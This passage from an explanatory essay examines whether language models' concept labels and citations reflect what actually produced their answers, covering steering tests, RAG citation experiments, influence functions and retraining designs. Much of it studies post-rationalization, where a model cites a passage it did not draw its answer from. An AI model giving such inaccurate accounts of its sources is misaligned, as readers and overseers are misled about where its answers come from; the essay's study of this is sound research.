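Steering shows how adding a concept's vector can change the model's output, but not whether that concept was responsible for an answer the model wrote without steering. The same limit applies to a result in the March post, where Guide Labs cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29% by suppressing concepts and copying in the activations of a refusal. Copying those activations could work even if the individual concepts were mislabeled.

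The words that each concept's vector makes more likely are better evidence of whether its name is accurate. The concept loss trains the model to detect concepts in text, not to make particular words more likely. Even so, when a language model compared these words with the concepts' names, it rated the match for the pretrained model's vectors, before any steering practice, at 3.73 out of 5, where 3 is a partial match and 4 is a good match with some noise. The names are therefore broadly right on average, but any particular name may be inaccurate.

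The coverage figure is weaker than it looks. It is calculated as

coverage = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's share of a token's score, without its sign. Suppose the known concepts add 5, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The coverage is 90%, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

Guide Labs reported in its launch announcement that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is more direct evidence that the model doesn't rely mostly on the residual. In smaller experiments, however, models trained without a residual were so much less capable that the researchers kept the residual.

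Both the coverage figure and the removal test include the roughly 100,000 unknown concepts. Training encourages these to carry everything that the known concepts leave out, so a model could score well on both measures even if its known concepts contributed little to its predictions. Known and unknown concepts also overlap, and the measure of their dependence rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when Guide Labs tuned the model to follow instructions. If an unknown concept duplicates part of Timber, suppressing Timber may not remove that information.

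All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, but the base model's weights are public, so outside researchers could test more directly whether the names match what the concepts do. They could have the model write about timber without steering, delete the Timber concept's share as it writes, and see whether the topic disappears. Deleting an unrelated concept with an equally large share would show how much of the change came from removing Timber in particular and how much from removing any share that large.

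## Testing whether a cited document is where the answer came from

A model can cite a document that fully supports its answer without having used that document, so citations need the same kind of test as the Timber concept.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and cites a passage in its prompt because it matches that answer. They call this post-rationalization, and the output is the same as if the model had taken the answer from the passage. They call a citation faithful only if the document was in the prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

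Internal citations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a newspaper story in the training data also reports that the Norrby mill has a larch wheel. A model could learn "larch" from the newspaper, then cite *The Norrby Tide Mill Reopens* because the title matches the question. The citation would pass any check of whether the cited document supports the answer. The title-guessing tests on RepliQA measure how common such guesses could be, but not whether a particular citation is a guess.

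### When several documents state the same fact

An answer may not come from any single document, as with the Moon's diameter. If either the article or the newspaper story is enough for the model to answer "larch", removing only one of them won't change the answer, even though together they are its whole cause.

If two documents contain the same fact, a developer could split the credit with the Shapley value, which averages each document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. The first to be added supplies the fact, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. This split is a convention, though it may be a fair way to divide a royalty. Both documents adjusted the same weights, and no further measurement would show that one of them was the real source.

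Copies of a fact also weaken tests that remove text from the prompt, and such copies aren't rare. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that for 30 of 145 questions whose expected evidence was on a single page, the document contained another copy of the fact. It often makes more sense to test whether the answer depends on all the documents that state a fact, taken together.

### Moving a citation by planting words

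Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and it wrote answers with citations. They then added a few words that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The added words don't help answer the question, so a model that cites what it used should ignore them.

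The new answer repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage this often:

| Where the words went | Cited the altered passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage it had cited for something else | 55% |

The last figure is hard to interpret because a model may cite a passage again for its original reason, regardless of what the testers add. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model again cited passages it had cited before in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them. They therefore counted only citations attached to the same claim.

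For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the gap doesn't show that citation has improved, because Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and chose the planted words differently.

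In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. They conclude that the model cited a source it had not used, but the test supports only the narrower conclusion that matching words can determine which passage the model cites. It doesn't show whether the name came from the Ledger passage or from the model's weights. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have been following its instructions by citing a passage that now contained the words of its answer.

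A citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful, because the original passage may match the answer's wording better than the altered passage does.

Training with rewards based mainly on the final answer did not help. Three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model moved their citations about as often as the original model did. One of them, R-Search, moved them more often on the web pages (5.9%). The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

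*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identifies internal components of Llama 3.1 8B that affect whether it writes a citation. Manipulating these components to induce citations or suppress spurious ones improved citation accuracy. However, an accurate citation can still be post-rationalized, meaning that the model did not draw its answer from the document it cites.

### Estimating a training document's influence

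A tester can edit a prompt and ask again, but can't edit a training document after the model has learned from it. Influence functions estimate what the edit would have done. For a training document d and a question q with its answer, the basic formula is

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here L(q) is the loss on the answer, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. Its gradient, ∇L(q), gives the rate at which that loss changes with each weight. ∇L(d) is the corresponding gradient for the document. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the document also makes the answer more likely.

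H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Dividing by it reduces the importance of weights that the rest of the data holds firmly in place. Suppose a model has only two weights, the question's gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second:

| Document | Gradient | Score without H | Score with H |
|---|---|---|---|
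| The Norrby article | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1/4 = 2.25 |
| A page of recipes | (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2/4 = 1.5 |

A positive score means that removing the document should make the answer less likely. The formula doesn't test whether the document states the answer. The recipe page doesn't mention the mill, but it also gets a positive score because its gradient happens to overlap with the question's.

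A model with 8 billion weights would need a Hessian with 8 billion rows and columns, so researchers use approximations. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues built one called TrackStar, described in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). TrackStar compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and scales all gradients to the same length, so that long or unusual texts don't dominate. They applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data, 160 billion tokens in total. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes.

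### Stating a fact and affecting the prediction

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to compare the passages that state a fact with the passages that most affect the model's prediction of it. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar, ten with BM25, which matches words, and ten with Gecko, which compares meanings.

They judged each list in two ways. A language model checked whether at least one of the ten passages entailed the fact. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, averaged over the ten passages:

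| Method | Facts with an entailing passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar's passages raised the probability about two and a half times as much as BM25's, but they were much less likely to state the fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

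The influence measure favours TrackStar because it takes a training step along a passage's gradient, and TrackStar chooses passages by their gradients. It also measures how one more training step on a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during training. For example, if the model learned a fact from a passage long ago, another step on that passage may change little. Chang and colleagues chose this measure because retraining a model of this size without each passage would take far too much compute.

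Many of the influential passages supported a guess. For the prediction that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics for the claim that Cadillac started in Detroit.

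These passages would be poor citations. TrackStar retrieved more entailing passages as models grew and trained for longer, so the two kinds of source may overlap more in larger models.

### Removing the documents that state a fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by removing training data and training again. They used mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and about 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. According to the annotations, 11,522 examples stated one of these facts.

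They removed those examples, or the same number chosen by another method, and retrained the model from its original starting point. TRAK and EK-FAC are two approximations of influence functions. The falls in accuracy are relative to models retrained with nothing removed:

| How they chose the 11,522 examples | Annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All the annotated examples | 100% | 9 points |
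| BM25 | 76% | 15 points |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 points |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC, with both of Yu and colleagues' changes | 28% | 46 points |

Removing every example annotated as stating the facts lowered performance by only nine points. A citation to one of those examples would therefore have supported the answer, but in most cases the model didn't need that example to produce it. Removing the examples selected by the best influence method lowered performance five times as much, even though most of the annotated examples were left in place.

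Accuracy on other facts of the same types also fell by 14 points, so part of that damage was not specific to the facts being tested. Some of the removed examples evidently taught the model what kind of answer a question needs, such as a language or a country, rather than the particular fact.

The model could also have inferred the facts from unannotated examples. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a similar problem with Persian training text. Deleting every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact did not stop the model from learning the fact. The researchers suspect that it learned the connection across sentences, and they chose to remove all mentions of the subject instead.

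Yu and colleagues also tested how repetition affects influence methods by teaching invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, fewer than 10% of the right documents were in TRAK's top 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%.

Changing the loss helped a great deal. With the ordinary loss, a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At a probability of 0.99 this factor is only 0.01, so the word that states a fact barely affects the score once the model has learned the fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens, so that one decisive word would still count in a long text. EK-FAC then found every right document in the simplest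 task. In a harder task with invented sorting rules, it found only 55% of the right documents, while BM25 found all of them because each rule had its own distinctive vocabulary.

### Finding the source among near-matches

FakeWiki, the benchmark in *DataDignity*, makes word matching less useful. Three language models wrote its 3,537 invented articles, and a filter discarded titles that seemed to match something real. The researchers continued pretraining nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on this text. They then asked five questions about each article and used various methods to rank the documents behind each model's answers.

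Rewritten versions of an article count as correct sources. The article's anti-document keeps its subject, its style and much of its wording, but omits or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. The researchers also disguised the questions, for example by swapping words according to a key or surrounding them with irrelevant text.

They compared eleven search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison between the model's internal activity when it reads a document and the output weights for the words in its answer. ScoringModel is a small network that learns from answers with known sources, with anti-documents among the wrong choices. The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten, averaged over the nine models:

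| Form of the question | Best search method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words swapped | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel did best throughout, but it had been trained on answers covering 80% of the articles, labeled with their correct sources. Ordinary pretraining data has no such labels. SteerFuse doesn't need them, but it scored only 2.0 points higher on average than the stronger of its two components alone, so the model's internal activity added little to text search.

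As with the invented biographies, a correct answer almost certainly comes from the article or one of its rewritten versions. The ranking methods don't test which of these affected the answer, and the researchers warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused it. The models apparently trained on the anti-documents too. If a model repeated an altered fact from an anti-document, it would have learned the fact there, but the benchmark would still count that document as the wrong source.

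### Telling the prompt from the weights

For a system that searches, just knowing whether an answer came from the retrieved text would help. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer tested whether probes of a model's internal activity can detect this.

The test required examples in which the answer could come from only one place, either the passage or the model's memory. Researchers chose up to three names from each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether the model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. In both cases, the passage ended with a cue for the model to complete with the name.

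For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a linear probe on the first generated token had an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92. The best probe reached 0.96 on the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone was enough to identify some of the answers but not most of them.

The probe also worked when Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. It classified 92% of those answers as coming from the weights, so it wasn't just detecting whether a passage was present. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe scored 0.541, close to chance.

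This weakness matters most when the prompt and the weights both contain the fact, which is when post-rationalization can happen. In these cases, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. But the passage always contained the answer's words, which the decoy test had shown can mislead the probe. There is also no independent record of which source the model used.

Other methods also have trouble when the model already knows the answer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that an attention head useful for locating answers in the prompt still attended to the answer's words there when the model answered from memory. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied methods that mostly remove parts of the prompt and so have the same problem as SelfCite's reward. On 1,987 cybersecurity questions,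 none of the four methods they adapted could reliably distinguish passages the model had trained on from passages it had not.

This kind of probe could warn a reader that an external citation may be post-rationalized. It can't check an internal citation, because all answers with internal citations come from the weights, and the probe doesn't identify which training document an answer came from.

### Training with and without the document

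To settle the matter for an internal citation, a tester would have to change the document and train again. For the Norrby article, this would mean training three versions of the model on otherwise identical text, then asking each which wood the new wheel is made of and where it learned that:

| Training text | The article is the causal source | The model learned the fact elsewhere and guesses the title |
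|---|---|---|
| Original article | "Larch", citing the article | "Larch", citing the article |
| No article | No reliable answer, and no citation to the article | "Larch", citing the article |
| Article altered to state ash | "Ash", citing the article | "Larch", citing the article |

The original model's answers can't distinguish the two explanations, but the other models' answers can. A model might also answer "larch" every time but cite the newspaper story instead when the article is missing or altered. Either document would then be enough to produce the answer, and the citation would at least depend on what the model had read.

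The altered version is the most informative. A model trained without the article might fail just because it was trained on less text about the mill, whereas "ash" could come only from the altered text. The tester would have to make the same change in any practice questions generated from the article. The tester would also have to keep the article's title on the list of permitted titles, since the model couldn't guess a title that had been removed.

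The effect on the answer is

average P("larch") over models trained with the article − average P("larch") over models trained without it

and the effect on the citation is the same difference for the article's title. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses this comparison to define how far a model has memorised a document. The averages are necessary because training is partly random. When Yu and colleagues retrained their model with nothing removed, it answered only 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average, though the original had answered all of them.

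No published study appears to have run this test on internal citations. Yu et al. came closest, but their model gave answers without citing anything. Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. used invented documents, but neither study tested whether removing a document also removes the citation to it.

One obstacle is the amount of compute required. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of 50 training examples separately. For each of 50 random seeds, it required one model trained on everything and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. This was feasible only because the experiment used the small model GPT-2 and 1,024 short training sequences. Testing the removal and alteration of 50 documents, one at a time with five seeds, would take 505 runs, including one per seed with no document changed. If each run took 320 hours, as Active Indexing's longest run did, the total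 would be about 160,000 hours.

A better design would test many documents in each run. The researchers could divide a collection of unrelated invented documents into three groups, then train three models so that each group is original in one, missing from another and altered in the third. With five seeds, this would take 15 runs and at most about 4,800 hours, and would test every document in the collection. The work on counterfactual memorization also used each run to test many documents, by training models on random subsets of the data. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the number of models as 400.

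The test is therefore feasible for continual pretraining on invented documents, but still impractical for a large model's full pretraining. Real documents would also need more careful grouping because they repeat one another's facts.

A model with removable parts might avoid some of the retraining. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article activates its own set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, and an operator can try to remove the article by switching those neurons off. The researchers compare the result with a retrained model. If the model also cited its sources, a tester could switch off the cited article's neurons and ask the question again. About 75,000 articles would share each neuron, though any two articles would have only about one neuron in common on average if the sets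 were random. Anything the rest of the network had learned from the article would remain.
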